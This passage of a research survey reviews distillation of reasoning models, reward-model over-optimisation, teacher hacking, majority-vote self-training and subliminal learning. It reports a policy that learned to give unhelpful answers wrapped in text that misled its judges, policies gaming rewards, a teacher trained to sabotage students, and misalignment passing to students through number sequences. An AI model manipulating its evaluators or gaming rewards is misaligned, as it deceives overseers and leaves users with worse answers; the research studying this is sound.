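*OpenThoughts* (2025), by Etash Guha, Ryan Marten and colleagues, is the main public study of how to build a reasoning dataset. The team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, varying one stage of the pipeline at a time: where the questions came from, how to mix and filter them, how many answers to collect for each, which answers to keep, and which model should write them. In most experiments, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on about 31,600 examples, then tested it on mathematics, coding and science.

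QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, produced better students than DeepSeek-R1 did. R1 scored higher on some of the target benchmarks, so a developer who chose the teacher by those scores would have picked the worse one.

Sampling more answers to the same question was nearly as useful as adding new questions. The team could make a dataset 16 times larger by sampling 16 answers per question, without finding more good questions. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples built from about 75,000 distinct questions. Taking questions from one or two good sources also worked better than mixing many sources for variety.

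The team tried several methods of filtering out doubtful answers, and none brought a significant benefit over keeping them all. This is surprising because most pipelines routinely discard wrong answers. One possible explanation is that filters remove mostly hard questions, and that a trace with a wrong final answer can still contain useful reasoning. The result applies to a strong teacher on these tasks, and a teacher that is usually wrong might still harm the student.

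The final student, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53 per cent on AIME 2025, 51 on LiveCodeBench and 54 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek's student of the same size, distilled from R1, scored 15 to 21 points lower across the three benchmarks. Both students were trained with plain SFT, so most of the difference probably came from the data.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that a trace's value depends on more than its correctness. The standard pipeline trains a teacher by reinforcement learning, discards the rollouts from that training, and has the finished teacher generate new ones. The team tried reusing the old rollouts, but simple SFT on them worked less well than the standard pipeline. They suggest that early rollouts, even correct ones, may lack behaviors that the teacher learned later.

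Tiwari and colleagues used a more careful recipe that did as well as the standard pipeline on average in mathematics and Python coding. It starts with SFT on questions that the teacher always solved, then applies DPO to questions that the teacher sometimes solved, pairing a right answer with a wrong one and going from easy questions to hard ones. Whenever the recipe needs a right or wrong answer, it picks the one to which the teacher gave the highest average token probability, because the students tended to give those answers high probability too. The researchers avoided generating about 76 million tokens this way. DPO without the SFT stage collapsed on the weaker students.

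There is also evidence from pre-training that a teacher can be too strong. Song and Zheng describe work by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who fitted curves to the performance of students distilled on ordinary web text. With the student's size and training budget fixed, better teachers helped up to a point and then made the student worse. Training for longer changed which teacher was best. The best teacher therefore depends on how much the student can learn, and a ranking of teachers for one student may not hold for another.

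### On-policy distillation against reinforcement learning

Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both methods start from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which has already gone through off-policy distillation. The report's AIME scores are averages over many attempts.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
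|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. Those hours exclude training the teacher, so they understate the compute needed by a company that doesn't already have one. Alibaba ran both methods itself, and outsiders can't tell how much it tuned the reinforcement learning.

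In October 2025, Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab repeated the recipe in a post called *On-Policy Distillation*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts examples, which brought it to 60 per cent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B then raised it to 70 per cent. They estimated that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million examples to reach the same score. That would take 9 times the compute if the teacher's text already existed, or 30 times if generating the text is included. They extrapolated the SFT result from a trend and did not train on 2 million examples.

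In a second experiment in the post, Lu and colleagues used distillation to recover some of the instruction-following ability a model had lost. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their company's internal documents, mixed with some chat data, and its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 85 to 79. They then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model, using ordinary chat prompts. Its IFEval score rose to 83, and its score on questions about the documents rose from 36 to 41.

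### What the teacher corrects

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines where in an answer a teacher's help matters. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 28.4 per cent of a set of competition problems, and the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved 76.9 per cent. The two models preferred different next tokens at about 14 per cent of positions.

The team edited the student's text as it wrote, without changing its parameters. At chosen points where the two models disagreed, they replaced the student's token with the teacher's first choice and let the student continue. With about 408 replacements per answer, covering roughly 90 per cent of the disagreements, the student reached 74.5 per cent, which closed nearly all of its gap with the teacher.

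Replacing a single token in a failed answer helped only slightly. The chance of success was 11.3 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent when the student tried again from the same place. The choice of which tokens to replace mattered more when there were many replacements. With about 25 per answer, replacing tokens where the two models differed most scored 15 to 18 points higher than replacing tokens at random. Words such as "wait" and "actually", which often mark a change of direction, were not significantly better places to intervene than random ones.

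Training the student is harder than correcting it. On-policy distillation removed about 35 per cent of the student's original disagreements with the teacher but introduced new ones equal to about 13 per cent of the original number. Across several pairs of models, the student's accuracy sometimes stalled or fell while its agreement with the teacher kept rising. A developer who tracks only the distillation loss could therefore fail to notice that the student is getting worse.

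### Teachers that are stronger but don't help

In the reverse-distillation experiment described earlier, distilling from a higher-scoring teacher returned a student to the level it had reached before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues found that a higher-scoring teacher can also have no effect. When they distilled JustRL-1.5B into the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, the student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap with its teacher. Distilling from the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, which scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, did not improve the same student.

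They propose two conditions for success. The first is that the teacher must have learned something the student has not. The two R1 models differed in size but had the same training, so the larger one had learned little that the smaller one had not. A 7-billion-parameter model that had received further reinforcement learning was a much better teacher for the same student.

The second condition is that the two models must reason in similar ways. The team measured this by the overlap between the student's most likely next tokens and the teacher's. The overlap rose from about 72 per cent to above 91 in successful runs but hardly changed in failed ones. The shared tokens accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the probability in both models, and training on them alone worked about as well as training on all of the student's top 16 tokens.

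The 72 per cent starting overlap came from a teacher-student pair that worked, so overlap is more useful as a warning sign during training than as a threshold to meet beforehand. Still, a comparison of two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar scores gives some support for checking overlap in advance. The teacher with the higher initial overlap produced the better student, and the other teacher's student never caught up, even after its overlap had reached the same level. But the teachers were also trained differently, so it is hard to tell whether overlap caused the result.

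The number of tokens compared at each position mattered less than DeepSeek's account suggests. Comparing only the token the student wrote worked about as well as comparing the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. The one poor choice was comparing only the student's most likely token, which made training unstable. These experiments used small models and mathematics, and the instability DeepSeek reports may appear only at larger scale.

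The main remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text before on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers. Throughout distillation, its average score on three mathematics benchmarks stayed above that of a student that skipped this step. But it had also seen far more of the teacher's output, so its lead could come from better compatibility with the teacher, extra training, or both. The same is true of NVIDIA's large gains from this step.

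An easier remedy is to use the teacher's own prompts. Wording the instructions as they had appeared in the teacher's training was enough to improve the student on all three benchmarks. Using the problems the teacher had trained on also helped, but it made the student's output much less varied, so the team recommends mixing in other problems.

### Teachers that favour wrong answers

In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how often a teacher's token probabilities favour a wrong answer over a right one. They had small Gemma and Qwen students write 16 answers to each prompt, then paired right and wrong answers to the same prompt and checked which had the lower distillation loss.

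The wrong answer had the lower loss on 22 to 39 per cent of mathematics prompts, depending on the models. The share was higher for general knowledge. On SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions, it was 59.7 per cent with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and 65.6 per cent with the larger Qwen3-32B. In those cases distillation would usually push the student towards the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues found a similar level of reliability in mathematics. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher average score per token than a randomly chosen incorrect one about three-quarters of the time. This was equally true of the teacher that helped and the one that didn't. A teacher can therefore score whole answers fairly well and still give token-level signals that don't help the student. The team suspects that the unhelpful teacher's signals partly cancel each other out, but has not tested this.

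Zhan and colleagues propose retraining the teacher with reinforcement learning. They reward it for solving the task and for writing text to which a small model assigns high probability, and penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. For Qwen3-8B, the share of wrong answers favoured fell from 36.3 to 31.6 per cent on moderately hard mathematics and from 47.6 to 36.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test.

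The students improved more than one might expect from those changes. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on the mathematics problems from 52.6 to 50.2, whereas distillation from the retrained teacher raised it to 61.5. A Gemma student gained much less, scoring 49.5 with the ordinary teacher and 52.3 with the retrained one. Part of the benefit may come from a better teacher, since retraining also raised Qwen3-8B's score from 62.5 to 66.3. The method also requires reinforcement learning on the larger model, which offsets some of the computation that distillation saves.

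Reversing one term in the reward produces a teacher that harms its students. This version of Qwen3-8B scored 65.1 on the same problems, but its student fell to 21.5. A company could use such a model to discourage copying. The team's explanation doesn't fully account for the harm. On MMLU-Pro, the harmful teacher favoured wrong answers 47.2 per cent of the time, close to the original's 47.6 per cent, yet its student scored 12.3 while the original teacher's student scored 45.7, so something other than that preference must have caused most of the damage.

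### Long answers and collapse

Li and colleagues cut off long student answers at various points and had the teacher finish them, to test how well a teacher can continue a student's text as it gets longer. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. By then the student had usually pursued one approach for too long for the teacher to correct the answer.

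Training therefore went worse with long rollouts. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best students, while limits of 10,000 and 15,000 led to collapses late in training. The student's predictions became erratic first at the ends of the answers, then earlier in them as training went on. Shortening the rollouts can help only with tasks that don't need long answers.

To explain the collapse described earlier, Cui and colleagues looked at the student's answers from before training and ranked them by the score that the teacher would give. The top-scoring tenth was unusually long and repetitive, and almost none of it was correct. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common. The student had learned exactly what the teacher's scores encouraged, which is why the loss gave no warning. (A later section covers experiments on this kind of exploitation, known as teacher hacking.)

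Their remedy is to ignore any answer that reaches the length limit. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, this raised the student's average over four mathematics tests from 10.16 to 13.24 per cent, even though only about a tenth of the sampled answers still contributed to training. With teachers of 8 and 30 billion parameters, the gains were 0.51 and 2.58 points.

The student that was first fine-tuned on the teacher's text scored even higher, at 16.38 per cent, and the collapse never began. But that student also had a higher score before distillation, so the 6-point difference overstates how much the fine-tuning helped distillation.

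Answers can also grow longer without a collapse. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, studied a variant with no stronger teacher. The student attempts a problem without the worked solution, and a frozen copy of the student, which is given the solution, scores the attempt. Averaged over three Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode, this training lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 53.5 to 50.7 per cent and made answers 17.9 per cent longer.

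The team tried scoring only 256 tokens of each answer. Scoring the first 256 worked best and the last 256 worst, but answers grew by at least 14.7 per cent either way. Methods that select tokens by their loss or entropy didn't help consistently. The study found no general remedy, although short rollouts gave small gains for some models.

### What merging specialists leaves out

DeepSeek and NVIDIA use on-policy distillation to merge specialist models, and their reports focus on the skills the specialists were trained for. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested what happens to other skills. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, each on a different mathematics dataset, and distilled them into the original model individually and together.

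On the easier tests, GSM8K and MATH500, students of a single specialist reached 97.1 per cent of their teachers' average score. On the harder AMC and AIME competitions, they scored 8.6 points below the original model. Merging two or three specialists by distillation lowered scores by 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 for reinforcement learning on the same mixtures.

The size of these losses depends partly on how the team sorted the tests. It counted a test as familiar only if all three specialists kept at least 97 per cent of the original model's score, so on every unfamiliar test, at least one specialist had already got worse. A further experiment avoids part of this problem by using a teacher that hadn't been narrowed, Qwen3-32B. This teacher was generally better than the student on the hard tests too, but students distilled from it on the same narrow datasets fell 3.0 points below their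 starting level on those tests.

One student also failed to combine skills from different teachers. It learned coding from one and how to handle long documents from another, and it improved on separate tests of both. But its score on questions about long pieces of code stayed at 44 per cent, while its teachers scored 50 and 58.

Wang and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Broader data.** They replaced a tenth of the arithmetic problems from GSM8K with harder ones from another dataset and kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The student then beat its starting scores on all five mathematics tests.
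- **Replay.** They added coding prompts on which the original model acted as the teacher, much as Thinking Machines had done with chat prompts. Scores rose on five of eight unfamiliar tests. On AIME 2025 the student went from 60.8 to 67.5 per cent, above the original model's 65.8, and lost only 0.2 points on GSM8K.
- **Editing the parameters afterwards.** They removed the part of the student's changes that didn't line up with the specialist's. This raised AIME 2025 to 65.0, just short of the original model.

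Broader data is the simplest remedy and had the most consistent effect. The large pipelines use much more varied data than these experiments did, so their losses may be smaller. The team ran most of its training only once, and differences of a few points on a 30-problem competition could change with another run.

### Can a student exceed its teacher?

Despite the ceiling on distillation described earlier, a student can outscore a teacher on a test, as NVIDIA's merged student and others have done. In the replay experiment, the student outscored both of its teachers, the original model and the specialist, on AIME 2025. Another of Wang and colleagues' students, trained on broader data, scored 100 per cent on AMC23, against 95 for Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. The usual version of that test has 40 problems, so the margin is probably two problems. On AIME, with eight attempts each, the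 same student only tied with its teacher.

Li, Xue and colleagues used self-distillation to train Qwen3 models in their quick mode, with a frozen copy in reasoning mode as the teacher. When tested in reasoning mode, the students averaged 56.2 per cent, up from 53.5 before training. The teacher could see the worked solutions, but the students still reached 55.4 without them, so the solutions were not the main reason for the gain. The training seems to have strengthened a way of reasoning that the models already had.

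The strongest evidence that distillation does not extend the range of problems a student can solve comes from Cui and colleagues. They distilled from JustRL-1.5B and raised a student's AIME score from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent, just under the teacher's 39.3. The trained student was far ahead of the untrained one when each had a single attempt, but the lead vanished at 256 attempts. The team then drew up to 1,024 answers from the untrained student on the problems that only the trained one had solved, and reviewed the solutions by hand. No problem remained that only the trained student could solve.

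In this experiment, distillation made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. The test somewhat favoured the untrained student, which got four times as many attempts on the disputed problems. Alibaba's results also weakly suggest that distillation can add new good answers. With 64 attempts per problem, on-policy distillation raised Qwen3-8B's score from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 per cent on AIME 2025, a gain of only one problem on each test, whereas reinforcement learning changed neither score.

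Training on the teacher's text is more likely to teach a student something new, because the text includes solutions the student would never have written. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of distillation expanded the range of problems a base model could solve.

Distillation can also make a student worse at problems where it already outperforms its teacher. Li, Hou and colleagues looked at problems that the student could solve and the teacher could not. When they replaced the student's tokens with the teacher's, accuracy fell from 31.2 to 18.8 per cent. The sample was only 16 answers, but a drop is what one would expect from a method that treats every disagreement as the student's mistake.

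Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling when a verifier supplies the reward. Wang and colleagues compared it with distillation on an artificial arithmetic task, using a very small network. The models practised two operations separately and then had to apply one after the other. Students distilled from specialists improved quickly and levelled off at 80 to 90 per cent. A model given a short round of SFT and then trained on both operations by reinforcement learning improved more slowly at first but eventually overtook them.

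## Experiments that push a labeller until it fails

The arithmetic experiment by Wang and colleagues based every reward on a known answer, so a higher reward meant better arithmetic. Scores from reward models and judges can rise without the answers improving. To detect exploitation, researchers need an independent measure of quality throughout training, but paying people to rate thousands of answers at every stage costs too much.

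Researchers usually use a stronger model as a gold-standard judge and treat its verdicts as correct. They train a weaker labeller on some of those verdicts, optimise a policy against the labeller, and track the policy's scores from both the labeller and the judge to see when over-optimisation begins.

### The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of completions. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against these reward models and plotted the gold-standard score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the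 original.

Two simple formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The original policy scores zero. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For best-of-n selection, the gold-standard score returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

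The team chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then tested it on a run with 60,000, where the KL divergence reaches about 10 nats. Developers rarely use that many samples. Lambert reports 10 to 30 for rejection sampling, which gives a divergence of at most about 2.4 nats.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could move further before the score fell. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but going over the same ones four times brought no improvement. Aouad and colleagues note that the study found no explicit law for the amount of data.

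A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model any more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

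Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

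Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this design cannot detect a gap between the gold standard and what people want. If the gold standard and the weaker labeller make the same mistake, a policy that exploits it will score well on both.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered this weakness in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale. Their gold standard was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored completions from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to predict these scores.

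Some of the judges gave a score immediately, while others, of up to 8 billion parameters, reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to reproduce the gold standard's written reasoning and scores, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for scoring close to the gold standard. The team used the judges to train three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, GPT-OSS-120B scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

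Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely over-optimised. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally produced a higher peak gold-standard score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall.

Two common safeguards also failed to stop the policies from over-optimising. In one test, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when scoring the policy. In another, the team added a penalty for KL divergence, but none of the four strengths they tried worked, even though the largest was 100 times the smallest.

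The reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. With judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' gold-standard scores kept rising. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (With the smallest reasoning judge, the scores still fell eventually, though less severely.)

When the team read the answers, they found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge was responding to ordinary requests with unhelpful answers, surrounded by text that misled the judge into scoring them highly. The team inspected more than 100 examples and found the same strategy throughout. The strategy also earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B, even though the judge's prompt included an instruction to give very low scores to answers written to manipulate it. Several attempts to strengthen that warning did not stop the strategy from working.

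The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In its creative writing section, the Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and not far behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. On the benchmark's harder, mostly technical prompts, the policy scored only 39.1 per cent.

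The team trained a second Llama policy with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. Training took about six times as long. The policy scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8. It too had learned to mislead the judge. The two Qwen policies did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

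Before using the judges for training, the team measured how well each agreed with the gold standard on 738 existing completions. The table gives this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
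| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Never became high |
| 8B, trained on the gold standard's short reasoning | 79.88 | Over-optimised more severely than with medium-length reasoning |
| 8B, trained on its medium-length reasoning | 85.99 | Better, but below the judges with long reasoning |
| 4B, trained on its long reasoning | 85.94 | Became very high |
| 8B, trained on its long reasoning | 89.34 | Became very high |

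A judge's agreement with the gold standard was a poor guide to training results. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but policies trained against it still over-optimised. The 4-billion-parameter judge with long reasoning had lower agreement than either of the 14-billion-parameter judges, yet its policies reached far higher gold-standard scores. A static test uses completions that other models have already written, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of text, including text that exploits the judge. Malik and colleagues found a similar gap between benchmark accuracy and training results for scalar reward models.

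Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold standard's reasoning makes a judge more effective. The results could also arise if a judge trained to reason like the gold standard, GPT-OSS-120B, learned its weaknesses too, so that both models overrated the same text. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured quality only with model judges. The early, slow improvement may have been real, but people would have to rate those answers to confirm it.

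### Teacher hacking

Distillation can fail in a similar way, because a teacher only approximates the behaviour that developers want. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as a student moving closer to its teacher but further from the distribution that the teacher approximates.

Their experiment uses three models. The oracle, Flan-T5-XL, has 3 billion parameters and serves as the ground truth. The teacher and the student, both much smaller, first learn from a limited number of the oracle's completions (25,000 for news summaries). The student then learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on responses to 200,000 prompts. Because the oracle is a model, the team could measure the KL divergence from the student to both the teacher and the oracle on held-out prompts.

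When the student trained for 50 epochs on one fixed set of teacher completions, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The student kept improving on held-out prompts by the measure it trained on, unlike a model that overfits in the ordinary way, so a developer without an oracle would have seen only progress. The damage was modest, though. In the main experiment, the distance from the oracle was around 19 nats and varied by about one nat over the whole run.

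The rise disappeared when either the teacher or the student wrote new completions for each batch. A student trained on a fixed set sees the same contexts repeatedly and can fit details of the teacher's behaviour that matter only in those contexts. New completions keep changing the contexts, so the student has to learn the teacher's more general behaviour.

Further tests support this explanation. The team kept the number of completions constant but used half as many prompts, with two completions each, or a fifth as many, with five each. The student came about as close to the teacher as before but ended further from the oracle. Keeping all the prompts and generating two or three completions for each brought the student closer to both. Training on a fixed set for only one to three epochs did no visible harm.

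Tiapkin and colleagues also suggest a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. With fresh completions, the student's distance from the teacher on held-out prompts fell along a straight line on a log-log plot. When teacher hacking occurred, the distance departed from that line.

Fresh samples do not always prevent collapse. In the case that Cui and colleagues examined, the student collapsed even though it wrote new text throughout training. The teacher-hacking experiments leave this kind of failure largely untested, because they used short tasks, such as summaries and translations, and teachers and students of at most 800 million parameters.

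### Labels from the policy itself

A developer can also do without a separate labeller. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model answer prompts, score its own answers and train on the resulting preference pairs, then repeated the process with the updated model. A few rounds are not enough to show whether the improvement lasts.

More recent studies ran longer loops with a simpler label. The policy attempts a mathematics problem many times, the most common final answer counts as correct, and each attempt with that answer earns a reward of 1. The method relies on the fact that a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. It needs no answer key, but it rewards agreement even when the answer is wrong.

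In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied majority-vote training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taking 32 attempts at each problem. They trained on three sets of problems and tested on recent AMC and AIME competitions. Peak accuracy was roughly double the base model's with each set. With two of the sets, it matched the peak from reinforcement learning with the correct answers.

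The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the correct answers kept improving accuracy gradually. The reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped as accuracy collapsed. The policy had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets when training exceeded two epochs.

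*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline under majority voting in three other Qwen models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples of the odd answers this method can produce. After 846 training steps on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel but again answered 0, and both answers earned the full reward.

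*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. This accounts for the collapse but makes the early gains harder to explain. If the vote on each problem can only reinforce the answer the policy already gives most often, the policy should never improve on problems where the majority answer is wrong.

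*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) resolves the puzzle by looking at a whole batch of problems instead of one at a time. All the problems in a batch update the same parameters. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the policy's answers to it, so a wrong label has little effect unless many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

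Suppose that 77 of the 256 problems in a batch, about 30 per cent, have wrong labels, and that each one pushes the update off course by one unit. The errors add up to 77 units if they all push in the same direction, but only to about $\sqrt{77}$, or 9 units, if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel.

Wilson and colleagues found that, in five Qwen and Llama models, the errors of majority votes were about as unrelated as those of a random reward. The average update pointed in the same direction under majority voting as with correct answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still raised the expected accuracy on 82 per cent of them.

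The team also deliberately corrupted correct labels. Flipping 30 per cent of them at random made the update smaller but left its direction intact. Flipping the same share by a single rule, targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. A learned reward model, which tends to favour the same kind of answer on every problem, also fell measurably short. These results support the earlier claim that noise cancels out over many labels but bias does not.

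The finding is consistent with the collapses. Wilson and colleagues compared updates at particular points in training, and in full runs the policy trained on correct answers still did better. Once a policy gives the same answer to every problem, its errors push in the same direction and no longer cancel out. Batch size may also matter. For one 4-billion-parameter model, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the useful signal outweighs the noise only in batches of more than roughly 37 to 50 problems, whereas Shafayat and colleagues used batches of 16.

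### Training the judge and the policy together

DeepSeek describes the scores of its self-judging policy as highly robust. One argument for training the judge and policy together is that the judge improves with the policy, so it may learn to recognise tricks that would mislead a fixed judge. The opposing argument is that they share parameters, so one update can corrupt both.

The majority-vote experiments favour the second argument. Shafayat and colleagues compared labels from the changing policy with labels that the base model produced before training. The fixed labels led to comparable accuracy and much more stable training.

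However, this is only indirect evidence about judges such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, which read whole answers and are themselves trained to judge. DeepSeek's claim remains unproven without a direct test. Such a test would train one policy with its current self as the judge and another with a frozen copy as the judge, and have people rate the answers from both at regular intervals.

### What the remedies achieved

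Early stopping works well if the developer can tell when performance peaks. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, about 174, along with their correct answers. Stopping when accuracy on these problems peaked kept the policy close to its best on every other test, because all the tests peaked at nearly the same step. But stopping can only preserve the accuracy already reached, which on DAPO was about 75 per cent of what training with correct answers eventually reached. For essays or advice, the equivalent would be to sample human ratings regularly, because in the study by Liu and colleagues the gold-standard score was still rising when the answers had become useless.

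A KL penalty is a weaker form of the same remedy. Gao and colleagues found that it slowed the policy's movement away from the original policy but did not improve the gold-standard score at any given distance from it. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Results for the four penalties in the Meta and Yale study suggest that it holds more widely.

Training on easier problems also helped when majority voting supplied the labels. Shafayat and colleagues kept only a third of the DAPO problems, either those the base model solved most often or those on which its answers agreed most often. Training stayed stable for three epochs and reached about the same accuracy as training on the whole set with correct answers. Choosing by agreement needs no answer key. It works because majority answers are more reliable on easy problems, so it offers little help with problems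 that the model usually gets wrong.

Verifiers had the clearest effect. When rewarded for correct answers, the policy kept improving on DAPO past the point where training with majority voting collapsed. No other remedy in these experiments sustained improvement when training on the full set, but verifiers work only for tasks with answers that a program can check.

Developers often recommend replacing the labeller during training, with new labels collected on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula instead of measuring it. If $k$ reward models each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, the predicted gain is

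$$\beta d \ln k.$$

With a single reward model, the gold-standard score equals $\beta d$ at the distance $d$ where it peaks. Using four reward models in turn would raise the predicted score at that distance to about 2.4 times the peak. This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good on the policy's latest answers as the first was on the original ones. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the steps become too small.

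Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges but did not test this. An ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes, because a policy then has to mislead several of them at once. In their own results, however, the Llama policy's answers misled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, two models from the same company, although the policy had not trained directly against either. Averaging those two judges' scores would not have exposed the problem.

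## Experiments on traits that pass unseen from teacher to student

A student can acquire a trait from training data that shows no sign of it, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues call subliminal learning. They released their study in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Reading the training data doesn't reveal such a trait, whereas the researchers in the Meta and Yale study noticed the policy's tricks once they read its answers.

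### Number sequences from an owl-loving teacher

In the basic experiment, researchers give a teacher model a measurable trait, either by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before each conversation. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduces one such prompt, which tells the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any continuation that refers to the trait or breaks the format. The researchers fine-tune a student on the rest, without the system prompt, starting from the same model as the teacher. Afterwards, they ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is. To account for any effect of training on numbers in general,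 they train a control student in the same way on numbers from a model without the trait.

Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the starting model. According to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), the student of the owl-loving teacher named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent without this training. Other teachers in the study were misaligned, meaning they tended to give harmful or antisocial answers. The filter for their sequences also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, but some of the students' answers still called for violence or crime. The title of Hughes's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026) comes from one of these answers.

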